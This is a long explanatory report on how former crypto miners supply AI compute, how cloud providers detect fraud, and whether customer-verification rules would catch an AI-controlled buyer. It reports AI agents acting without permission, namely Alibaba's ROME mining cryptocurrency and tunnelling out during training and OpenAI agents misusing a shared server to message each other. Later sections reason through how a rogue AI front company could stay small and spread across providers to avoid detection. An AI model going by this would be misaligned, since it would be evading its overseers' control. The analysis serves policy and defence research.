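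Bitcoin's mining formula needs almost no memory, so manufacturers build it directly into an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip that performs a single task. A Bitcoin ASIC cannot do the arithmetic of an AI model or store its weights, so a warehouse full of these chips provides no AI compute, however much power it uses.

Ethereum mining required repeatedly reading from a dataset of several gigabytes, so it depended more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. Ordinary GPUs have plenty of fast memory, so they mined Ethereum well. In September 2022, a change known as the Merge ended Ethereum mining at once. Transactions are now added by people who lock up coins as a deposit.

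### What became of the Ethereum GPUs

Shortly before the Merge, Ethereum's miners were making about 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3060 Ti, a popular gaming card, managed about 60 million, which gives:

900 trillion ÷ 60 million = 15 million cards

This figure is rough, because older cards were slower, the best cards were twice as fast and some miners used ASICs designed for Ethereum. Many owners sold their cards to gamers, and others switched to smaller coins, where rewards soon shrank as more miners arrived. Some owners now rent their cards to AI customers, which helps explain why token-paid networks list so many consumer GPUs.

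Most of these cards have too little memory for a large model. A typical mining card had 8 to 12 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-gigabyte card can hold at most a 16-billion-parameter model, with no room left for working memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would need at least 12 of these 8-gigabyte cards, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 175.

Former mining machines also tend to have slow links between cards. Mining moves hardly any data between the card and the computer, so miners often attached six or more cards to one cheap motherboard through adapters that carry at most about a gigabyte a second. The H100s in one server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second. Slow links hardly matter when each card runs its own small model, since loading 8 gigabytes takes only about eight seconds, but they slow down a model split across several cards. An owner can fix this by putting fewer cards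 on better motherboards, but that costs money and doesn't add memory to the cards.

### From Atlantic Crypto to CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-known company to have moved from GPU mining to AI. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025). When cryptocurrency prices collapsed two years later, they renamed the business and raised money to buy as many GPUs as they could from struggling miners.

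CoreWeave was already renting GPUs to AI customers before the Merge, but mining still brought in $9.7 million in 2022, 61% of its revenue, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). Its total revenue rose from $15.8 million that year to $1.9 billion in 2024.

The old mining cards contributed little to that growth. CoreWeave had about 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and more than 250,000 two years later, most of them from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Even if all 17,000 had been mining cards and stayed in service, they would have made up only 7% of the 2024 fleet. CoreWeave paid for the rest largely with borrowed money, and by the end of 2024 lenders had committed $12.9 billion.

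As CoreWeave grew, it became less useful to short-term renters. Long-term contracts brought in 20% of its revenue in 2022 and 96% in 2024. These contracts were usually take-or-pay and lasted two to five years. The other 4% of 2024 revenue was about $77 million, enough to rent 2,200 to 2,900 H100s around the clock for the year at on-demand prices of roughly $3 to $3.90 an hour. Most on-demand revenue had historically come from customers who also had long-term contracts, so new customers got even less.

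CoreWeave's backlog of orders has kept growing. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a backlog of $132.5 billion, or about nine years of revenue at that quarter's pace.

### What Bitcoin miners can offer

Bitcoin miners have no chips useful for AI, but they do have land, grid connections, substations and rights to power, which AI data centres need and cannot get quickly. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners' real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* also reports an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that producing one bitcoin cost listed miners about $80,000 in cash on average in early 2026. Bitcoin traded at around $70,000 in June. Some miners were still making money. VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026), which looks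 mainly at power costs, puts six of them between $36,000 and $65,000 per coin. VanEck is an investment firm that may own shares in these companies.

*Hyperscaler Deals*, a tracker of miners' contracts with AI customers, describes three types. In a colocation deal, the miner provides only space and power, so it has no GPU-hours to sell. In an AI cloud deal, the miner buys the GPUs and sells compute. In a joint venture, the miner and its partner share ownership and operation.

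Most miners choose colocation, and the price of chips helps explain why. One megawatt can power about 480 GB300s, which would cost $34 million to $41 million at the earlier estimate of $71,000 to $85,000 per GPU. VanEck estimates that a new building costs $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, so a miner that wanted its own GPU cloud would have to spend three or four times as much on chips as on the building.

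### The contracts

The table shows six of the larger deals. The last column divides each contract's value by its length and its megawatts.

| Miner | Tenant | Announced | Megawatts | Length | Value | Value per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | June 2024 to February 2025 | 590 | 12 years | $10.2 billion | $1.4 million |
| Cipher | Amazon Web Services | November 2025 | 300 | 15 years | $5.5 billion | $1.2 million |
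| IREN | Microsoft | November 2025 | 200 | 5 years | $9.7 billion | $9.7 million |
| TeraWulf | Anthropic | July 2026 | 401 | 20 years | $19 billion | $2.4 million |
| Core Scientific | AMD, a chip designer | July 2026 | 530 | 15 years | More than $14 billion | $1.8 million |
| Hut 8 | An unnamed developer of frontier AI | December 2026 | About 200 | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million |

The figures come from the companies' own announcements, as reported by The Block for CoreWeave, CryptoRank for Amazon and Microsoft, Bizouati-Kennedy's *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (2026) for Anthropic and AMD, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) for Hut 8's lease. The power figures are not all comparable, because IREN's 200 megawatts is the power available to computing equipment, while Hut 8's is the supply from the grid, part of which goes to cooling.

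IREN earns far more per megawatt than the others because Microsoft is paying for GB300s as well as a building. Its contract is the only AI cloud deal in the table, but it commits the chips to Microsoft for five years. The 2026 leases bring in more per megawatt than the colocation deals of 2024 and 2025, which suggests that AI companies are now willing to pay more for power.

The smallest of these contracts is for about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 14,000 B300 servers, so a company with 17 servers of its own would have to host them elsewhere.

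Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Bernstein in which Applied Digital, TeraWulf and Hut 8 held $89.7 billion of the $133 billion in contracts as of 23 July. Hut 8's December lease raised its total to about $35.4 billion, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026). Bizouati-Kennedy's August total for the industry is lower, at $114 billion, so the two counts must differ in what they include.

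### Why miners want a tenant with good credit

On their own, VanEck estimates, these companies pay a cost of capital in the middle to high teens, meaning the yearly return that their lenders and shareholders together require. A tenant with a strong credit rating brings it down to between 6% and 10%, because lenders then rely on the tenant to pay. A new building earns only about 12% to 15% of its cost each year before financing. Suppose a miner builds 200 megawatts at $11 million each, or $2.2 billion in all, and earns 13.5%:

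yearly gain = building cost × (return − cost of capital)

The miner gains $143 million a year if its cost of capital is 7% but loses $55 million a year if it is 16%, so the same building can make or lose money depending on who signs the lease.

Even an established GPU cloud may not have good enough credit for a miner to finance a building. Stocktwits' *Bitcoin Miners Face Roughly $50B Funding Gap* reports that the neocloud Fluidstack took space at a TeraWulf site in New York under contracts worth $3.7 billion, and that Google agreed to cover up to $1.8 billion in exchange for an 8% stake in TeraWulf. An unknown buyer would lack such a backer, and paying cash for a few months would not help the miner finance a building that takes many years to pay off.

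Miners that can convert existing buildings cheaply are an exception. Riot Platforms, another miner, spent only $3 million to $4 million per megawatt to convert buildings for AMD, and VanEck estimates the yearly return at 28% to 32%. With that return, a miner could pay 16% for its capital and still make a good profit, so it could take a riskier tenant. But Riot chose AMD, and in June it was talking to hyperscalers about the rest of its power.

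### How long conversion takes

AI places stricter demands on a building than mining does. A miner can switch its machines off when electricity is expensive and restart them later. According to Bizouati-Kennedy, AI tenants typically require the site to be available at least 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and the operator pays a penalty if it falls short. The site also needs advanced cooling, steadier power and spare fibre connections.

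The quickest projects use power that is already connected. Hut 8 expects to finish its 200 megawatts in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after announcing the lease. Cipher's first delivery to Amazon was due eight months after their contract. Larger projects take longer. Anthropic's first space from TeraWulf is due in the second half of 2027, and AMD will not have all of its 530 megawatts until the end of 2028.

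Delays are likely, because many of these companies have little experience building for AI and still have to raise the money. VanEck estimates the group's near-term funding shortfall at about $50 billion. Permits are also getting harder to get. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new permits for hyperscale data centres above 50 megawatts.

### How much reaches short-term renters

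If miners have built a quarter of the 7.5 gigawatts in Bernstein's count, about 1.9 gigawatts is ready. That could power around 900,000 GB300s, though many of the buildings hold older chips and some of the power goes to cooling.

Core Scientific accounts for a large part of the supply that former miners have added. It billed customers for 485 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Most of that capacity is probably leased to CoreWeave, since Core Scientific's AMD leases have not started. Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026) reports that colocation now brings in 92% of the company's revenue and that it plans to stop mining by the end of the year. In February, analysts expected AI to supply 71% of its 2026 revenue, according to S&P Global (2026).

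Capacity leased to a neocloud can still reach short-term renters if the neocloud sells some of it by the hour. CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 is the best available guide to how much it sells that way. Applying its 4% on-demand share to all the finished capacity gives:

1,900 megawatts × 4% ≈ 76 megawatts, or space for about 36,000 GB300s

This is probably too high for the buildings leased directly to AI developers, which want the compute for themselves. It could be too low for IREN, Bitdeer and HIVE, the miners that VanEck identifies as having AI cloud businesses. Assuming they sold another 100 megawatts by the hour, the share would rise to about 9%. For comparison, Nvidia's new programme with its partners is more than three times as large.

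HIVE could add the most to the rental market, since it hopes to build a site with more than 100,000 GPUs. At $71,000 to $85,000 each, the chips alone would cost $7 billion to $8.5 billion, but the company was worth only about $1 billion in June. Lenders would probably want long contracts before financing the project, which would leave few of the GPUs for short rentals.

Miners may help short-term renters more by giving large AI companies other data center space. Anthropic's 401 megawatts at TeraWulf could hold about 190,000 GB300s. If Anthropic gives up rented GPUs as that space opens, other customers could rent them. SpaceX is similarly already offering the H200s that Anthropic reportedly does not plan to keep. But AI companies have mostly added new capacity while keeping what they already rent, and the TeraWulf site will not be complete until early 2028.

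## How often do cloud providers catch fraudulent accounts and illicit use?

Cloud companies report how many fraudulent sign-ups they block but rarely how many they miss, so outsiders can't work out what share they catch. The known cases lasted from a few hours to more than three years. In almost all of them, someone suffered a loss, such as a provider with an unpaid bill, an account holder charged for a stranger's use, or the victim of a scam. A customer who paid on time and harmed nobody would have shown few of the signs that exposed these cases.

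Many of the cases involve cryptocurrency mining, because mining turns computing straight into money that is easy to move.

### Mining on free accounts

Many clouds give new customers some free computing, and some criminals open accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency with it. The best-documented operation is PurpleUrchin, which the security firm Sysdig exposed in October 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that the group had opened more than 130,000 accounts on services such as GitHub and Heroku. Cyware dates the start of the operation to August 2019, more than three years before it was publicly described.

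Unit 42 found that the group worked fastest in November 2022, the month after Sysdig's report made its activity public. It was then opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, or 4,300 to 7,200 a day if it kept up that pace. Software created the accounts and solved some of the CAPTCHAs.

According to Cyware, the group used as much processor time as it could before losing access, and paid with fake or possibly stolen cards. Unit 42 also found unpaid balances on some platforms. Closing any one account would therefore have done the operation little harm, since a new account cost the group almost nothing.

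Free accounts are a poor source of compute for AI. PurpleUrchin mined on ordinary processors, and the large clouds give new accounts few or no GPUs.

Sites that host AI apps have a similar problem. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of security on such sites, found mining code in 43 apps, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The Replicate app offered to enlarge images and ran on Nvidia A100 GPUs, so anyone who paid to use it also paid for the mining. Some apps disguised the mining program as ordinary software, so the researchers probably missed others.

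### The company with 10,000 students

Charles Parks posed as a growing business to get far more computing than a free trial offers. Between January and August 2021 he took more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known clouds and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. He opened numerous accounts under various names and companies, and falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once.

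The providers raised his limits and let him defer payment, according to the office's earlier announcement, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Staff noticed questionable data use and growing debts and asked him about them, but he deflected their questions.

Parks' monthly average of about $440,000 would rent around 60 H100s at today's hyperscaler prices or 220 at neocloud prices, enough to hold three to 12 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. His scheme would be harder to repeat in 2026, because a provider that has sold out of GPUs has little reason to extend credit to an unproven customer.

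Police arrested Parks in April 2024, two years and eight months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors have not explained in either announcement what ended the scheme.

The amounts also show why miners rarely pay:

mining income per dollar of computing = $1 million ÷ $3.5 million ≈ $0.29

Anyone who paid the clouds' prices for that computing would have lost about 71 cents of every dollar. Mining on a large cloud therefore makes sense mainly for people who don't intend to pay, and they always either leave a debt or cause someone else to be billed. An AI agent that earns more than its rent doesn't have this reason to default.

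### Hijacked accounts

Taking over another customer's account is theft rather than a purchase, but the cases show how long misuse can last on an account with a good record.

On 9 January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency through hijacked cloud accounts, according to a Europol statement reprinted by the Council of Europe and IEU Monitoring (2024). The suspect allegedly used the accounts to create a million virtual servers (Constantinescu, 2024). Each server would have earned about $2 on average, so most must have been small or short-lived. If the ratio of computing cost to mining proceeds was the same as in Parks' case, the computing cost about $7 million.

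The operation began in 2021, and the cloud provider gave Europol information about compromised accounts in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. The arrest came a year later. Europol's statement emphasises the "huge cloud bills" that such schemes leave for account holders, so customers' complaints may have alerted the provider, though Europol does not say how the provider found out.

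Other thieves steal logins to accounts with companies that sell access to AI models, then run the models at the victim's expense. Security firms call this LLMjacking. MSSP Alert reports that researchers first put the possible cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day, then at as much as $100,000. One victim owed $30,000 after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day. Such estimates come from companies that sell protection against these thefts, and the daily figures are what an attack could cost if nobody stopped it.

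Some groups make a business of reselling stolen access. Truesec, a security company, describes one operation that involved almost 33,000 internet addresses running software that shares out and resells access. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft describes a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected customer logins that had leaked onto public sites and used them to get into AI service accounts. Microsoft named four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a civil lawsuit.

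The problem continues. An August 2026 article in Business Standard reports a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques it had observed from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Microsoft (2026) lists stealing "AI serving capacity" among the ways attackers exploit AI.

According to MSSP Alert, a stolen login may show up only as unusual sign-ins or a jump in usage. Thieves who try to make as many requests as possible before the login stops working cause such a jump. Someone who added 5% to a large company's normal use would be much harder to spot.

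A rogue AI could use a stolen login of this kind to do work with the developer's model, but the developer would still run and monitor that model on its own machines. The AI could not install its own weights there. To do that, it would need an account that can rent GPUs.

### Renting addresses for scams

Criminals also rent cloud machines for their internet addresses. A company can block an address that only criminals use, but it can't easily block a large cloud that its own suppliers use. Scoop's *Attackers Turn To AI Services And Cloud Infrastructure As Cyber Threats Evolve* reports that criminals host phishing pages and control malicious software from cloud platforms, where their traffic is hard to distinguish from ordinary business traffic.

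The person who rents the machines is often a front for the people who use them. The US Treasury sanctioned one such middleman, Funnull, in May 2025. It accused the company of buying internet addresses in bulk from large cloud providers and selling them to people who ran fake investment sites. Americans had reported more than $200 million in losses linked to those sites.

Renters of this kind can attract attention even if they pay every bill, because their scams have victims. A victim or a security firm can trace a fake site to its address, and the provider can match the address to an account. But with this kind of detection, the provider learns of the fraud only after the harm has started.

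Shutting down a middleman can have a limited effect. Microsoft disrupted RedVDS, a service that many users of the phishing kit Tycoon2FA relied on to send their emails. Phishing linked to the kit fell 54% from December 2025 to January 2026, and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) suggests that the disruption may explain some of the fall. Phishing linked to the kit then rose 44% in February, to about two-thirds of the December level.

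### An agent that mined during its own training

In one case, the user was an AI. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that writes and runs software. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the case in a section on safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

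The engineers then compared the alert times with their own training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions behind this traffic without being told to, and that no task required them.

In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have let someone outside bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. The agent also used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* attributes this behaviour to the agent's reinforcement learning. Alibaba's team responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

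The account comes only from the developer and doesn't give the number of GPUs, the duration or the sum of money. It also describes GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to the agent, so the agent never had to open a cloud account or persuade a seller.

The case is still the most direct evidence on how a cloud might notice an AI using compute without permission. A security system detected the mining from its network traffic, because mining software has to communicate with other computers in a recognisable way. The team needed the model's logs to trace the mining to the AI, and an ordinary cloud provider would not have those logs for a customer's AI. If the agent had used the spare GPUs to run more copies of itself, its traffic might have looked like normal work.

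Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that its own agents were misusing an internal server. According to the timeline in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an agent in training first attacked the shared server on 8 May, and others soon used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July, after the agents had overloaded the server. They were back four days later. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on 13 July, four days after it began, and OpenAI caught the agents again on 19 July.

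### What providers count

Microsoft publishes the largest totals. Its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts, rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to its partner programme and blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour, or about 14 billion over the year. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report describes the same 1.6 million as "bot-driven or fake account sign-ups".

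To judge how well these defences work, one would need a different number:

catch rate = fraudulent accounts caught ÷ (fraudulent accounts caught + fraudulent accounts missed)

Microsoft's totals give only part of the answer. One program can try thousands of times, so the number of blocked attempts is also a poor measure of how many people made them. Even a small failure rate can let through many accounts. If Microsoft stopped 99.9% of 14 billion attempts, 14 million would succeed.

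Many fraudulent accounts do get through. Microsoft has also disrupted a group it calls Storm-1152, which was responsible for 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. Dividing that number by the number of blocked attempts would not give a failure rate, because the two cover different periods. Neither figure separates ordinary Microsoft accounts, such as those used for email, from cloud accounts that can rent GPUs. The $4 billion depends on how much Microsoft thinks each failed fraud would have cost, so it can't be compared with losses such as Parks' $3.5 million.

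Google publishes a time to detection for break-ins rather than fraudulent accounts. The median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, longer than the year before, according to daily.dev's *M-Trends 2026*, which summarises the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant. Tomlinson and Valerio (2026) explain that the data come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The median excludes intruders who have not been found, so the true figure could be much longer.

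The fourteen-day figure doesn't show how fast a cloud provider spots a fraudulent customer, because it covers intruders in somebody else's system, whose owner has a strong reason to look for them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) has the same limit. It covers how attackers broke into customers' systems in the second half of 2025, and a fraudulent customer who opens an account in the normal way doesn't need to break in. Unpatched software overtook weak or missing passwords as the main way in during that period, according to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*.

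Smaller providers may miss more fraud and illicit use. Nanos and colleagues warned at the end of August 2026 that many neoclouds have weak security, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a similar warning in September, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*.

### Who would notice a customer who pays?

The known cases are a biased sample, because people mostly notice fraud or illicit use when they lose money or come under attack.

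| Case | Time before it came to light | Who bore the cost | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpleUrchin | More than three years | The providers | A security firm's investigation |
| Parks | Eight months at most | Two providers | Unusual data use and unpaid bills |
| Mining through hijacked accounts, Ukraine | Up to two years | Account holders | A provider's report, perhaps after customers complained |
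| Stolen access to AI models | Three hours in one case | Account holders | Bills, odd logins or a jump in use |
| Phishing and scam sites | Varies | The victims | Traces from the sites and emails back to the provider |
| ROME | Several training runs | Alibaba | Firewall alerts |
| OpenAI's agents | About eight weeks | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | An overloaded server |

The smugglers who bought chips for China are an exception. They paid the sellers in full, and investigators pursued them for breaking export law. No agency has a similar reason to investigate an ordinary American company that rents 32 GPUs and pays every month.

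Suppose such a company is a front for a rogue AI running a few copies of an open-weight model. Its card works, its balance stays positive and its traffic looks like that of any small software business. The provider could tell from billing data that the GPUs are running inference, but thousands of legitimate customers do the same. Providers can identify mining software by its traffic, whereas most GPU customers rent the machines to run language models.

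An alarm for odd behaviour would also catch many innocent customers. Imagine a provider with 100,000 customers, ten of which are fronts for rogue AIs. An alarm that flags 90% of the fronts and only 1% of everyone else would flag:

9 fronts + 1,000 ordinary customers

Staff would have to investigate about 112 customers for every front they found, and each investigation would annoy a paying customer. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever providers are looking for something rare. Staff would also need to know what to ask, and Parks answered providers' questions well enough to keep going.

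Scale is one of several things that could still expose the company. Opening thousands of accounts creates patterns that a single provider can see, and renting a large cluster involves a credit check and contact with a sales team. A customer who stayed small and used several providers would avoid both, because cloud providers do not routinely pool customer records.

The AI's money could also expose it. If the AI paid with stolen funds, investigators following the theft could reach the provider even though the provider had no complaint of its own. The AI also has to keep earning money to rent compute. If it does this through scams, the victims may report them, but honest freelance programming may have no victims.

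The most useful warning would probably come from the developer of an escaped model, who could tell clouds what to look for, such as the size of the weights or the addresses the model had contacted. This depends on the developer knowing about the escape and telling the clouds promptly, and on each cloud being able to search its own records. If anyone could download the model's weights, there would be no escape for the developer to report.

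## Would customer-verification rules catch an AI-controlled buyer?

Customer-verification rules would probably catch an AI that uses fake identity papers, if someone checks the papers with the issuer. They would probably miss a real company whose officers take instructions from an AI, because everything on its forms could be true. As of December 2026, the United States appears to have no general rule of this kind. The BIS rule that took effect in November covers customers based in China and other embargoed countries, and only above the computing power of about 750 H100s. Running one copy of a capable open-weight model takes between two and 18 H100s.

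### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

American efforts to identify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who had been renting servers in the United States and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The order applied to infrastructure clouds, which rent out machines for customers to run their own software on, so it included GPU rental.

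The Commerce Department published a proposed rule three years later, on 29 January 2024. Cloud providers would first have to determine whether each customer was American. For foreign customers, they would collect a name, an address, an email address, a phone number, the means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to manage the account. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning any person who held at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The checks would also apply to free trials, and foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to run them too.

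The proposal left each provider to choose how to verify this information, based on the risk it saw. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could get an exemption.

The proposal also included an AI reporting requirement from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce after learning that a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large model useful for malicious hacking. The order's interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a single cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed.

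When Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks, but Commerce appears never to have issued those checks as a final rule. Lawyers and analysts later still described broad customer verification as something that new legislation would bring. For example, Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told cloud companies to expect customer verification as a result of a bill then before Congress.

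### The Remote Access Security Act

That bill responds to a gap in export law. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers trying to get around the chip controls.

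The first version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package and stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. The House passed a revised version in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. BIS would still have to write the rules, including any customer checks.

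The Senate version has sponsors from both parties: David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment describes industry groups and foreign governments that object to the bill as wary of sweeping new powers over a service that crosses borders.

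The law firm Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not released the text of the defence bill.

### What the November rule covers

BIS acted without waiting for the bill, and its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), places the restriction on the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides certain customers with a significant amount of compute. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

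Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, that gives:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s at 8 bits, so about 300 of them reach the threshold, or fewer if their faster 4-bit arithmetic counts. TPP measures capacity, so renting 750 H100s for a day counts the same toward the threshold as renting them for a year.

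The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together. If a data centre starts serving covered customers on this scale after the original sale, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they had no part in exporting the chips.

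A customer is covered if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a covered place, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the covered places as Macau and more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Iran. The same test already applied to sales of the chips themselves, a requirement that Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) dates to November 2023.

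To apply the test, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in those countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This is the closest the rule comes to a know-your-customer duty. Data centres that already served covered customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

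The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Checking where a customer is headquartered is a poor way to catch a rogue AI, because an AI has no headquarters and could act through an American company. The rule also targets foreign data centres, so it does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States. The rule's due-diligence duty could still help investigators, because providers that ask who owns their customers keep records that police can search later.

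### Rules outside the United States

India goes further than the United States in identifying ordinary cloud customers. In 2022, its computer-security agency, CERT-In, ordered cloud companies, data centres and providers of virtual servers to keep their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers for at least five years after a customer leaves. The records must also show who owns the customer and the purpose of the rental. The order sets no minimum rental size, so it covers a customer renting one GPU.

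China has required real-name registration for many internet services since 2017, and its large clouds ask customers to prove who they are. In January 2026, a US Bureau of Industry and Security rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China on the condition that the receiving company use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

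The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates the companies that build and use AI systems. Developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Act does not require cloud providers to verify who rents their GPUs. Singapore licenses AI data centres, and the opinion article *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard* (Compute Forecast, 2026) presents this approach as a template for other countries. A government can withdraw such a licence from a careless operator, and could add customer checks to the licence conditions.

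### What researchers have proposed

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer-verification rules for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking, where banks must verify their clients and report suspicious ones. They argued that renting out compute gives a government finer control than selling chips, because a provider can limit the quantity and suspend access at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold.

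Under the proposed scheme, government and industry would agree on a compute threshold that captures the development of the most advanced models, and update it as technology changed. Providers above the threshold would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would acquire the staff and expertise to run the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

The threshold keeps the burden off ordinary customers, which makes the scheme much easier to pass into law. It also means the scheme would not cover an AI that rents only enough GPUs to keep running. Egan and Heim designed it with the training of new models in mind and acknowledged that it would not address every risk from AI.

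In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four jobs: securing AI systems and the machines they run on, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. This wider role is better suited to catching a rogue AI than an identity check alone. An AI that passes the identity check might still do something a provider could notice, and someone has to be ready to act on it.

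A draft law from Vanderbilt University (2025) would write customer verification for cloud providers into statute. The fate of the 2024 proposal supports this approach, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day, which is how the requirement to report training runs ended.

### How the thresholds compare with the needs of a running model

Regulators chose their thresholds to catch training, which takes far more hardware than running a finished model. The table converts each threshold into H100s and gives the number of model copies those H100s could hold at 4 bits per parameter.

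| Threshold | H100s | Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks in the 2024 proposal | None: every foreign account | – | – |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 750 | 41 | 375 |
| METR's level of concern for a rogue population | 10,000 | About 550 | 5,000 |
| Training reports under the 2023 order | 50,000 | About 2,800 | 25,000 |

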